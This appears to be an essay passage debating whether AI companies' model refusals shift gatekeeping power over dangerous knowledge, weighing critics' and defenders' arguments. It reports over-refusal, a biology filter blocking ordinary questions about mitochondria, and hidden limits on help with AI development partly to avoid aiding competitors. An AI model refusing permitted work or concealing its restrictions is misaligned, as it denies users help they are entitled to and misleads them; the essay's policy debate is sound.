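Restrictions, like unrestricted access, can shift gatekeeping from one party to another. A journal editor who publishes a virology paper has decided that people may read it. If a company's model refuses to explain the paper, the company has in effect overruled the editor for everyone who depends on the model to understand it.

The more accurate complaint about this change is that it passes power from many gatekeepers to a few. Critics often describe it as a transfer from public institutions to private companies, which is only partly right, since commercial publishers own many leading journals and most newspapers are private too. An editor who wrongly rejects a paper affects one author, who can try another journal, whereas a badly set filter affects all of a company's users at once, as happened when Anthropic's biology filter blocked questions about mitochondria.

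Critics can also point to conflicts of interest. A company may restrict an answer because it is dangerous, might lead to a lawsuit or would help a competitor, and the user often can't tell which. Anthropic's hidden limits on help with AI development were partly meant to avoid helping competitors. A public body may have bad motives too, but voters can replace its leaders, courts can review its decisions, and the public has a right of access to its information.

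The alternatives may also get worse over time. Şimşek reports a projection that search engines will send publishers over 40% less traffic within three years. If newspapers and specialist sites lose their income, some will close. Anyone who then follows Lewin's advice to check which channels open when another closes will find fewer places for a user to look after an AI model refuses them.

Defenders of company control can reply that a company can't avoid deciding, because answering every question is a decision to let the public bear the risk. Its model also writes a new explanation for the person who asked, which is more than leaving a book on a shelf. We generally expect people who supply dangerous things to take some care over who gets them, and even Mill accepted some checks on the sale of poisons.

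Companies can also see how people misuse their models, and they can change a filter within days, while a legislature might take years. A private refusal usually threatens freedom less than a government ban, because it leaves the original paper online, lets other companies answer and doesn't send anybody to prison. Most of the public institutions that might do the job better don't exist yet. The Pathogen Data Board, for example, is still a proposal.

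These defences are in tension. If users can easily get the same answer elsewhere, a refusal does little to limit their freedom or to stop an attacker. If they can't, the refusal may stop the attacker, but the company has the kind of power that critics fear. Defenders can escape this dilemma only if honest users have alternatives that attackers lack. A virologist can ask a colleague, use her university's library or apply for verified access, while someone planning an attack may not dare to. The defence is therefore weakest for independent researchers, journalists and laboratories in countries that a company doesn't serve, because they may have no more alternatives than the attacker does.

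A public body could limit the companies' power by defining the restricted subjects and hearing appeals, while companies ran the filters. Companies could still react quickly, and users could appeal to someone other than the company that refused them. But the public body would have to publish its rules and explain its decisions. The secrecy around the US framework for testing AI models suggests that returning control over access to a government would not necessarily make the restrictions easier to see or challenge.
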